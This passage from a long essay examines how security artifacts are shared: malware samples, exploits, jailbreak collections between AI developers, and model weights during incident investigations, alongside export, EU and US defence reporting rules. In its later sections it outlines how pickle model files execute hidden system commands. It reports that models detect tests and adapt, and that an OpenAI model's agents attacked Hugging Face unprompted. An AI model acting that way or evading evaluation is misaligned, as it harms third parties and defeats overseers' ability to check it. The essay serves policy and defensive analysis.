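An ordinary hash on a warning list misses any altered copy of the malware. US-CERT's report partly compensates with a fingerprint called ssdeep, which programs can compare piece by piece to find similar files. An attacker can defeat that as well by repacking the whole file. He can also evade the byte patterns, but he would have to rewrite the part of the program they come from, so they last longer.

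A summary can also leave a reader's next question unanswered, as US-CERT's does. According to other published reports, the malware encrypted the key to the victim's files with a second key, so that only the attacker could unlock it. In US-CERT's laboratory, the malware instead wrote the first key, unencrypted, to a text file on the victim's disk. A victim trying to recover the files would want to know which account was right, or whether there were two versions of the malware. Someone had to run the sample again to find out, because the reports alone could not settle the question.

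The analysts also acknowledged that they had not directly observed the malware using stolen passwords to spread in their laboratory, though they thought it likely that it did. US-CERT described such reports as initial findings and invited readers who needed more analysis to ask for it. That seems the right way to run a lower tier, because people start with the description and someone who holds the sample can answer their next question. The arrangement stops working if the laboratory deletes the sample after writing the report.

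### What the law allows and requires

Sending information about an exploit to another country can require an export licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on export controls for arms and for goods with both civilian and military uses, added intrusion software to its lists in 2013. The controls cover tools that create, deliver or command such software, and the technical knowledge for developing it. Security researchers complained that they might need a licence to explain a flaw to a foreign vendor.

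In December 2017 the members excluded technical knowledge exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Under both definitions, the recipient must be responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the work. US export rules have contained the same exclusion since 2022. A separate US exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, allows many exports of the controlled tools themselves. The exception does not cover some countries and government customers, or any case where the exporter knows that the recipient will use the tool to break into systems without permission.

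The export rules therefore match tiered sharing fairly closely. Under the exclusion, the laboratory can explain the exploit to a foreign server manufacturer but not to a foreign company that is merely curious, although other exceptions may apply. Information that is already public generally falls outside the controls.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. All three go through one reporting platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

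The 72-hour notification must describe the general nature of the flaw and the exploit. The Act doesn't require the exploit code, so the authorities at first receive only a description. The manufacturer also states how sensitive it considers the information.

The national team normally passes the notification to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional circumstances it can delay this for as long as strictly necessary, for instance while a coordinated disclosure is under way. ENISA usually still receives the details during the delay, but the Act allows the national team to withhold them from ENISA too in a few narrower cases, such as when sharing them would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that a notification exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit and that someone has raised security grounds for withholding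 the rest.

How well this works depends on the national teams, which have had less than a month's practice. A platform that collects descriptions of unfixed flaws from every manufacturer in Europe will attract spies even if it contains no exploit code, because a skilled attacker who knows which component is faulty has much less searching to do.

### When the proof of concept is the attack

Exploit code can also harm the person who receives it. Anyone can upload a program to GitHub and claim that it demonstrates a flaw. Soufian El Yadmani, Robin The and Olga Gadyatskaya of Leiden University tried to measure the problem in *Beyond the Surface* (2022). They collected GitHub projects presented as exploits for flaws from 2017 to 2021. They compared the internet addresses in the code with lists of known malicious ones, checked the programs against VirusTotal and decoded scrambled text to look for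 hidden commands.

The first version of a study of proof-of-concept exploits reported signs of malicious intent in 4,893 of 47,313 projects, or 10.3%. A revised version reduced this to 899 of 47,285, or 1.9%. The drop shows how much the result depends on what counts as a sign, since an address can be on a blocklist for reasons unrelated to the project. Even the lower figure is about one in 50, which should worry anyone who downloads several proofs of concept a week and runs them on an ordinary laptop.

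Attackers still use the trick. In December 2024 Datadog Security Labs described a group that had planted fake proofs of concept on GitHub and stolen login keys from people who ran them, apparently including security researchers and other criminals. Private messages aren't inherently safer. In January 2021 Google reported that North Korean hackers had befriended security researchers online, proposed working on a flaw together and sent them a software project containing hidden malware.

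This danger is another argument for tiers, because a system administrator who only wants to know whether a server is vulnerable doesn't need to run a stranger's code. The vendor does, and has to assume that the code may be hostile. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) warns readers not to trust reports automatically. CERT/CC keeps a separate testing network behind a firewall, and recommends virtual machines as the easiest way to check a report's claims. Small vendors and volunteer maintainers may have no such setup, so a coordinator that reproduces the flaw first protects them as well as advising them.

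### What AI developers share with each other

The leading AI companies have built their own version of the top tier. In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) divides this information into three categories. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models and the people behind them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

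The companies seem to share the first category more fully than the other two. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* gives "information and artifacts" related to jailbreaks as examples of what members may share, but mentions only information for threats and capabilities. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, so each can try the actual attacks on its own models.

This makes sense if a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, because each company then has something to fix. CERT/CC faced an early form of the problem when it published a warning that every classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) trained by the standard method, gradient descent, was vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead it. CERT/CC could not name a single vendor to contact, because the method's inventors couldn't repair other people's products and nobody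 had a list of the products that used it.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information, which TLP labels don't. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A member can use a competitor's jailbreak to strengthen its own defences, but not to gain a commercial advantage. The Forum reports that the sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it hasn't published figures or named an attack that the sharing stopped, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

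Legal uncertainty may be preventing some sharing. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a congressional subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what they can share under competition and export law. He directs the Forum, so he has an interest in the answer, but the difficulty is real. The export exclusion for vulnerability disclosure assumes that the recipient is responsible for a fix, but a company that receives a jailbreak for a competitor's model can't know whether it has the same flaw until it tries the jailbreak.

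### Why a model flaw is hard to describe

Suppose one developer warns another that its model gives dangerous answers when a user spreads a forbidden question over a long conversation. The second developer tries this on its own model, which refuses. The testers can't tell from the description whether the model resists the attack or they chose the wrong words. The exact text would be a much better test, although they would have to keep it away from their own AI tools.

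Even the exact text of a jailbreak may not be enough to reproduce it. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a jailbreak might succeed three times in 100 attempts, and someone who tries it ten times will probably see no successes. The result also depends on the version of the model, the instructions its developer gives it and the safeguard classifiers around it. A useful report would state all of these, along with the number of attempts and what the sender counted as a success.

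The recipient still can't reproduce the original failure if the model belongs to somebody else. When the hospital's laboratory reports a flaw in a file-transfer server, it can install the same version as the manufacturer and see the same failure. With a private AI model, outsiders usually have only black-box access, so they can put the same questions to it but can't find out why it failed. If the developer has since changed or withdrawn the model, they can't even repeat the questions. They can still check whether their own models have a similar weakness, which may be all they need for defence, but that isn't enough for an investigator who wants to know why this particular model misbehaved.

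Descriptions of dangerous capabilities are also hard to verify. If a company tells its competitors that its new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, they can test their own models for the same ability and tighten their security, but they can't check the claim unless the company gives them access to the new model.

It is also hard to say when a collection of old jailbreaks becomes safe to publish. The embargo on a software flaw naturally ends with the release of the fix. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a filter, but a reworded version may still get through. The Frontier Model Forum considers some tools too sensitive for public release and plans to share them more widely within the field.

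The holder of the artifact also decides who counts as a fixer, and it may leave out companies that need the artifact. A seventh company whose model has the same weakness as the other six needs the working jailbreak just as much, but it isn't party to the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum intends to try sharing with other AI developers and to set up further channels with governments where needed. It keeps this sharing separate from official oversight. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, it said it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting and advised against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, because it worried that companies would then tell each other less.

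## The case for keeping model weights in place and admitting the investigator

Nobody can recall leaked model weights, which is the main reason to leave them on the owner's computers and bring the investigator to them.

### Why weights are harder to share than malware

OpenAI acknowledges that a determined attacker can retrain its open-weight models to stop refusing dangerous requests, and that it can't intervene. If the weights of an unpublished model leak, its owner is in the same position.

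Vetting the recipients may not prevent a leak, because a single careless or dishonest recipient can cause one. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released to approved researchers in February 2023. Soon afterwards the full model, including its weights, was on the public file-sharing network BitTorrent.

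Most of the packaging analysts use for malware is meant to stop someone from running a file by mistake. This is hardly a danger with plain weights, which are only numbers and need other software and a lot of hardware to become a working model. The danger is that someone will copy the weights and run them on purpose. Strong encryption protects them in transit, but the recipient has to decrypt them to use them.

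Size matters too. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and each takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes:

- 1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes
- 2 terabytes × 8 bits per byte = 16 trillion bits
- 16 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The model would take 4.4 hours to transfer over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection running at full speed throughout. A 5-megabyte malware sample would take 0.04 seconds over the same connection, and two seconds over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second.

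The size of a model's weights doesn't prevent theft on its own, but it can give the owner a chance to notice. A 10-gigabit connection can send a 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes, and a drive that holds it fits in a pocket. If the machines that hold the weights can send out only 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes 18.5 days. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025 to make such a theft slow enough to notice. To send an investigator a copy, an owner would have to lift such a limit or load the weights onto a drive, and a thief could exploit either.

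The recipient would also need somewhere to run the model. The standard version of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 H100s. A small assessor would probably have to rent the machines from a cloud company, where the weights could also leak. The owner already has hardware and software that can run the model.

RAND, an American research institute, has published a scale for judging how well an organisation protects its weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues describe 38 ways of attacking them and define five security levels by the attacker that the defences should be able to stop:

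| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or a dishonest insider |
| 4 | A leading state's cyber agency in a standard operation |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, when the weights are a top priority |

*Securing AI Model Weights* defines level 3 as protection against attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million to spend. It describes level 5 as out of reach at the time of publication, and says companies would need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

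RAND advises developers to reduce the number of copies of their weights and the number of people who can access them. An investigation that copies the weights increases both. If a developer at security level 4 sends its weights to an assessor at level 2, a crime syndicate that the developer's security would have stopped can steal them from the assessor.

### Stolen weights, malicious model files and models that misbehave

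An investigator who asks for "the model" may be in any of three situations, and the case for keeping weights in place is stronger in some than in others.

If someone has stolen the weights, investigators want to know who copied them, when, and where the copies went. They will find most of this in access records and network logs, and will seldom need to run the model. If the police find a suspicious model on a seized server, they can compare its hash with the owner's, and a match shows that the two files are identical. But changing a single number in the model changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't rule out theft. Someone then has to compare the models themselves, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to fingerprinting methods that test whether one model derives from another. The police should take the seized copy to the owner for this test, since the owner already has the weights. Bringing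 the owner's copy to the police would create another place where the weights could leak.

A model file that carries malicious code is malware, and a laboratory should receive it as malware. Attackers can hide code in model files because many developers save their models with pickle, Python's tool for serialisation, which means turning an object in a computer's memory into a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. One instruction can fetch a function by name and another can call it. An attacker can therefore add instructions that fetch the function for running system commands and use it to download a program. The command runs as soon as the victim loads the model. The model may then work normally, so the victim has no reason to suspect anything.

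In February 2024 JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run malicious code on a user's machine. Hugging Face had already developed a safer format, safetensors, which contains no instructions to run, so the software that loads a file only has to read the numbers in it. The file starts with a header that lists each block of numbers with its type, shape and position, and the rest is the numbers.

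PyTorch, a popular program for building models, still uses pickle. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has restricted by default what the instructions in a pickle file can do. This is weaker protection, because the software has to distinguish harmless instructions from dangerous ones. A researcher later disclosed a way around the same restriction in earlier versions. Even a safetensors file can contain a model that someone has trained to misbehave, and the download may include separate files that run like any other program.

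An investigator can often send a laboratory the malicious code without the weights. PyTorch normally saves a model as a ZIP archive, with the pickle instructions in one small file and the weights in others. A company that has loaded a malicious model could send the small file and a hash of the whole archive. The laboratory would need the rest only if the instructions used something hidden in the weights.

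The third situation, in which the model itself caused the incident, is the hardest. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and an investigator would want to know why. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a proposal on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, starts with whether the model knew that OpenAI didn't want it to do this. One suggested experiment is to tell the model that OpenAI's researchers will be watching closely and see whether its behaviour changes. Somebody has to run the model for this, probably many times and with the same tools it had in July, but the investigator doesn't need to take away a copy.

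### Asking questions through a restricted interface

The simplest way to give access in place is to let the investigator send inputs to the model and receive its outputs through a connection, while the weights stay on the owner's machines. The owner can extend this access, for instance by switching off the safeguard classifiers, offering earlier versions of the model, or showing the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

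An investigator who has only the model's inputs and outputs can establish what it does in given circumstances and how often. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who tabulate the methods available at each level of access, expect such findings to be the hardest to get accepted in court. If the owner also provides grey-box records such as logs, the investigator can say what probably caused the incident but still can't test whether the training data was responsible.

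She also needs to know which model she is querying. Owners sometimes update a model without telling its users, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving a model's version as an unsolved problem. An owner could connect her to a better-behaved model, either to hide something or through carelessness.

Even the right model may behave differently during an investigation. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) warns that models increasingly detect tests and adapt their answers, which is a particular problem for tests of deception. Apollo tests models for a living and would benefit from deeper access, but the problem it describes is real. A model's good behaviour under questioning is therefore only weak evidence that it behaved well before.

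Investigators with black-box access can try to get round these limits by training a substitute model on the real model's answers and examining the substitute's internals. Thieves use much the same technique, known as distillation, to copy models. Hurel and colleagues therefore suggest that contracts prohibit evaluators from collecting answers in this way. An investigator who signs such a contract gives up one of the few ways to look for a cause from outside.

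### Working on the owner's premises

An investigator who needs more than answers can work in the owner's offices, on the owner's equipment. When METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the researchers used OpenAI-issued devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This rule stops anyone from taking the weights out on a laptop, but investigators can still remember what they saw.

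If the owner allows full access, the investigator can use the white-box methods in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's table. She can compare the weights before and after a round of training, measure activity inside the model while it runs, look for a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), and estimate which training examples contributed most to an answer. Together these methods can support a detailed account of the cause, and another expert with the same access could repeat the work. Some are difficult to use on very large models, though, and the results may be hard to explain to a court.

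Someone on site can also study how the company used the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests come too late to prevent harm while the developer is using the model internally, and they reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

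The investigator will find it hard to show that she has seen everything. The owner decides which files her account can open, and she can't ask for a file she doesn't know about. The owner can also record which files she opens and work out from them which explanations she is considering. If the case goes to court, the other side's expert will want to check her work and will have to get the same access from the same owner.

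### Running an approved computation in a secure enclave

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer that even its administrator can't look into. It allows an investigator to analyse the weights without seeing them:

1. The investigator writes a program to carry out the analysis. The owner checks that it won't give the weights away.
2. The computer loads the program into the enclave. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key built into the chip, so that both sides can confirm which program is there. This step is called attestation.
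3. If the hash matches the approved program, the owner's system gives the enclave the key to decrypt the weights. The program runs, and the investigator receives only the result.

Suppose the investigator suspects that a model has a backdoor but doesn't know which phrase triggers it. Her program could try 100,000 phrases, measure the activity inside the model for each, and return the ten with the strangest readings. She then knows which phrases to study, and the weights stay secret. She can also encrypt her list of phrases so that only the enclave can read it, which keeps the owner from learning what she suspects. That is difficult when she is working on the owner's laptop.

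An enclave can also help show which model she is examining. Her program can hash the weights, and she can compare the result with a hash the owner recorded before the incident. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since then. She still needs reliable logs to show that this version was running during the incident.

Enclaves work best for questions that the investigator can define in advance. Early in an investigation, she may not know what she is looking for, and each new idea means another program for the owner to check. The owner also has to limit the results, because a program that returned enough numbers about the model would eventually reveal it.

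The hardware is not completely secure either. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from enclaves on recent Intel and AMD machines. It requires equipment that costs less than $1,000 and physical access to the server, so an owner who puts an enclave in the investigator's office must trust the investigator not to extract the weights. The same attack could let a dishonest owner forge the attestation. If neither side trusts the other, a third party should house the machine.

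### RUSI's proposals for outside access

Hurel and colleagues try to match security measures to the risks of each kind of access. They held three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and elsewhere. Google supported the project.

RUSI's summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* makes four recommendations:

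- Don't let worries about security obstruct evaluations that are critical to safety.
- Use the same terms for levels of access.
- Adopt shared security practices, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and only for a limited time.
- Learn from incidents and revise the framework regularly.

The second recommendation matters because the existing terms already cause confusion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define grey-box access as excluding the model's internals. Hurel and colleagues use the same term for partial access to those internals, which can include permission to retrain the model on new data. An investigator promised grey-box access should ask which kind she will get.

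The framework centres on a table that rates the risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high. Permission to read the weights carries a high risk of theft. Permission to change them is the most dangerous overall, because someone could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects everyone who later uses the model. Querying the model is among the least risky kinds of access, but the risk that someone will bypass the safeguards is still high. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative.

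An investigator should ask for read-only access whenever that is enough, if only because nobody can then accuse her of altering the evidence. If she has to retrain the model as an experiment, she should work on a separate copy inside the owner's systems.

To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues suggest enclaves, records of each session, security screening for staff and working environments that don't allow data to be exported. They want access to expire automatically, because an attacker can use a forgotten account months later. The developer is responsible for most of the technical measures and shares responsibility with evaluators for most of the procedures and contracts.

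The framework covers evaluators that a developer has agreed to admit and explicitly excludes regulators and law enforcement. Two of its proposals would need changing for an incident investigation. One is that evaluators request only the access their task requires, but an investigator may not know what she needs until she has looked. The other is that contracts require the destruction of data, but an investigator has to keep records in case someone challenges her findings. A neutral custodian could hold those records instead.

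### What OpenAI agreed to in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The terms show how much access a developer under heavy public pressure was willing to give, although the organisations are not investigating a particular incident.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The newsletter thezvi quotes the separate arrangements at length:

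| Assessor | Task | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and approved staff, for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints, records of the model's activity and monitoring records from that run |
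| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, and staff who can explain them, for six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | Models' internals; findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo has published the fullest account of its terms. It will send a team of six to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI may withhold information when providing it is technically infeasible or when withholding it protects security or intellectual property. OpenAI has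 agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may question, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee OpenAI hasn't selected approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

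Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions.

Critics compared these terms with a September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that assessors would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

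Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. According to the newsletter thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. The newsletter adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example, but its first assessment covers only the training run.

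OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

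The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, since an OpenAI researcher doesn't need permission to ask a colleague a question. Apollo's freedom to describe the restrictions is still valuable, because its readers will know when evidence is missing. In an incident investigation, restrictions on talking to staff could do more harm than restrictions on the weights, because the engineer who first noticed something odd may not be on the approved list. Nobody can pass on a trillion numbers in conversation, so the risk of losing the weights doesn't justify limiting access to staff, though an owner may have other secrets to protect.

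### When the weights should move

Keeping weights in place works only if the owner will preserve them and give honest access. If customers accuse a developer of deliberately training a model to mislead them, the developer has an obvious reason to delete the relevant checkpoint or show investigators a different one. A court would then have good grounds to order a copy, just as it might order the seizure of a suspect's hard drive.

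An honest owner may also be unable to keep the evidence. Saving 100 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model takes 200 terabytes, so a developer may routinely delete old ones. A bankrupt company may lose the machines that store them. If an intruder or a misbehaving model still has access to the owner's systems, a copy stored elsewhere may be the only one investigators can trust. If the developer has already published the weights, there is no secret to protect, so investigators should download them and check that they match the version involved in the incident.

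Investigators can move a copy of the weights without anyone being able to run it. The investigator and the owner could compute a hash of the weights together, encrypt them and give the encrypted copy to a neutral custodian. They could split the decryption key between the custodian and the court, so that neither could open the copy alone. If the owner is a suspect, it should not hold part of the key, because it might lose that part on purpose. The copy protects the evidence from deletion while the court decides whether anyone needs to examine it. Any examination can take place in an enclave or a supervised room, on hardware that the suspect doesn't control.

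The court should also consider what the weights could prove. If the question is whether managers ignored a warning, their emails will probably be more useful. If the weights are necessary, the court has to balance their value as evidence against the damage a leak would do. Leaking a small customer-service model would mainly hurt the company that built it, so an ordinary confidentiality order might be enough. If the model can break into well-defended companies, a leak could harm thousands of people with no connection to the case.

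## Should those who judge compliance receive the artifact?

A court can appoint experts to examine dangerous evidence, but the officials who judge whether a company met its security duties often have no laboratory. The clearest rule on what these officials may receive is in US defence purchasing, where contractors must not send malware to the official who manages their contract.

### One break-in under the US defence clause

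The rule is in a clause that the US Defense Department puts in all its contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf products. The current text is the department's *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). Contractors know the clause as DFARS 252.204-7012, after the department's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement. The department, also now called the Department of War, has since reorganised those rules, but JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* lists this clause as unchanged.

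Suppose a company makes parts for military aircraft. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its staff find an unfamiliar program on a server that holds technical drawings. The clause gives the company 72 hours from discovery to report the incident, so it has until 9 a.m. on Thursday.

The company reports to the DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3) through a Defense Department website, using a digital certificate that proves its identity. According to DC3's *DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE)*, the report should identify the affected contracts, describe the attacker's technique and explain what happened to any protected information. The company can send what it knows by Thursday and add the rest later.

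Once the company has isolated the program, it must also submit it to DC3. The clause adds, "Do not send the malicious software to the Contracting Officer." The contracting officer, who signs and manages the contract for the government, may give the company DC3's instructions for submitting malware but may not take the file. DC3 accepts files through a special portal or a one-time upload link, and tells companies never to email them.

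The company must also keep images (complete copies) of the disks in all the systems it knows were affected, along with relevant recordings of network traffic, for at least 90 days after reporting. This gives the department time to decide whether it wants them. If it does, the contracting officer sends the company a written request, but DC3 receives the copies, which also contain the malware.

Meanwhile, DC3 emails the contracting officer an encrypted copy of the incident report. She notifies the office that ordered the aircraft parts, which can ask her to assess whether the company complied with the clause. The steps are in guidance attached to the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a June memo that the department replaced in July to change how officials treat the Chinese company Alibaba:

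1. She consults the cybersecurity staff of her part of the department.
2. She asks the company how it had implemented NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for private networks that hold sensitive government information.
3. She assesses whether any of those protections were inadequate or missing at the time of the break-in.
4. She sends the assessment to the office that ordered the parts, the department's chief information officer and the contracting officers for any other affected contracts.

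The guidance repeats that she should never receive malware directly from the contractor. The Department of Defense's *PGI 239.7603-3 Cyber incident and compromise reporting* contains the same instruction for contracts with cloud companies.

Under the department's rules, a reported incident "must not, by itself, be interpreted as evidence" of inadequate security. A company might otherwise worry that reporting a break-in amounts to admitting negligence. The version in the Department of Defense's *Subpart 204.73* uses "shall not" instead, with the same effect.

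This protection is narrow. The break-in alone does not count against the company, but the contracting officer must still consider it as part of an overall assessment of the company's compliance. If the report shows that the attacker got in through an administrator's account protected only by a password, she can ask why the company hadn't set up the second login check that NIST SP 800-171 requires, and the answer may count against the company.

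### Why the officer doesn't receive the malware

Neither the clause nor the guidance gives a reason for keeping malware from the contracting officer, but one likely reason is safety. A contracting officer probably works on an ordinary office computer, and if she saved the malware in the contract file, a colleague might open it. DC3 has malware analysts and a system for receiving dangerous files.

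The other possible reason is that companies might be slower to hand over evidence if it went straight to an official who could penalise them. DC3 would then have fewer samples to draw on when warning other contractors.

The rest of the procedure fits the safety explanation better. DC3 sends the contracting officer the company's incident report, which is easier to read than the malware and likely to be more embarrassing. If the department wanted to keep damaging evidence from her, it would surely withhold the report too. The guidance also only prevents her from receiving malware directly from the contractor, and doesn't prevent DC3 from telling her what the malware does.

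The department says it protects the information in these reports because disclosing a company's confidential information could cause the company substantial competitive harm. That explains why officials must guard the report, but it is irrelevant to who should receive the malware.

DC3 does more to encourage candour when reporting is voluntary. Companies can tell DC3 about suspicious activity that their contracts don't require them to report, such as a failed attack. DC3 anonymises these reports and shares a company's identity only with its consent. Law enforcement agencies have access to the mandatory reports. The Department of Defense's *Guidance to Stakeholders for Implementing Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement Clause 252.204-7012* (2015), which covered an earlier version of the clause, warned that the results could support the prosecution of "any person or entity". The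 separate route for malware therefore doesn't guarantee a contractor leniency.

### Limits on using a report against the company

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a US law from 2022, deals with the fear of punishment more directly. It will require many organisations in 16 sectors, including energy and healthcare, to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

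The Act bars federal, state and local governments from using information to regulate or penalise a company if they obtained it solely through the company's report to CISA. It exempts regulators that expressly let companies meet the regulators' reporting rules by reporting to CISA. Nobody can use the report as evidence in a lawsuit either.

The word "solely" means regulators can still inspect the company, ask their own questions and act on the answers. The 2024 draft of the detailed rules would cover about 72,000 defence contractors that already report under the defence clause, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). If the aircraft-parts company reported its break-in to both CISA and DC3, the contracting officer could still use the copy from DC3.

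A company that fails to report can lose the protection. CISA can subpoena the information and, if the answers may be grounds for a penalty or prosecution, pass them to a regulator or the Justice Department. Emil Sayegh, who runs the security company CyberSheath, told Infosecurity Magazine that this will turn CISA into "a meaningful enforcement authority". But the new powers are mainly for making companies report, and they don't make CISA the judge of whether a company's security was good enough.

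CISA would nevertheless hold the artifact, because the 2024 draft requires a company that has a copy of the malware to include it with its report. CISA could analyse the sample and warn others, but other agencies could not use the report to punish the victim. This matches CISA's stated purposes in Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026), which are to help victims, spot trends and warn other potential targets.

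None of these reporting duties is in force yet. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date. The final text may differ from the draft, which critics called too broad and too vague about which incidents companies must report.

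### What a reviewer can miss

A contracting officer who follows the defence guidance relies heavily on two accounts written by the company under review, the incident report and the description of the company's security. She has to consult cybersecurity staff, and someone may have inspected the company's protections before the break-in, but she has no direct evidence of how the attack worked.

Malware can contain evidence that contradicts the victim's account. The data wiper NotPetya used an exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March 2017, three months before the outbreak. If a victim claimed that nobody could have prevented the infection, a reviewer might never ask whether the company had installed the fix unless they knew about the exploit. The exploit alone wouldn't prove negligence, because NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords and could infect machines that were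 up to date.

DC3 may notice such a contradiction when it analyses the sample, but the guidance doesn't require DC3 to tell the contracting officer. A negligent company could then keep its contract because the people who understood the evidence weren't judging its compliance. If the compliance assessment begins four months after the report, the company may also have lawfully deleted its disk images by then.

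CIRCIA's limits could also protect a careless company. A regulator that first hears about a break-in from a CISA report has to find independent evidence before it can act. The company may then argue that the regulator's whole case came from the protected report.

These objections are serious, but sending the contracting officer the malware would not answer them, because she couldn't tell from the file which flaw it exploited. She needs an analyst's findings and a way to question them.

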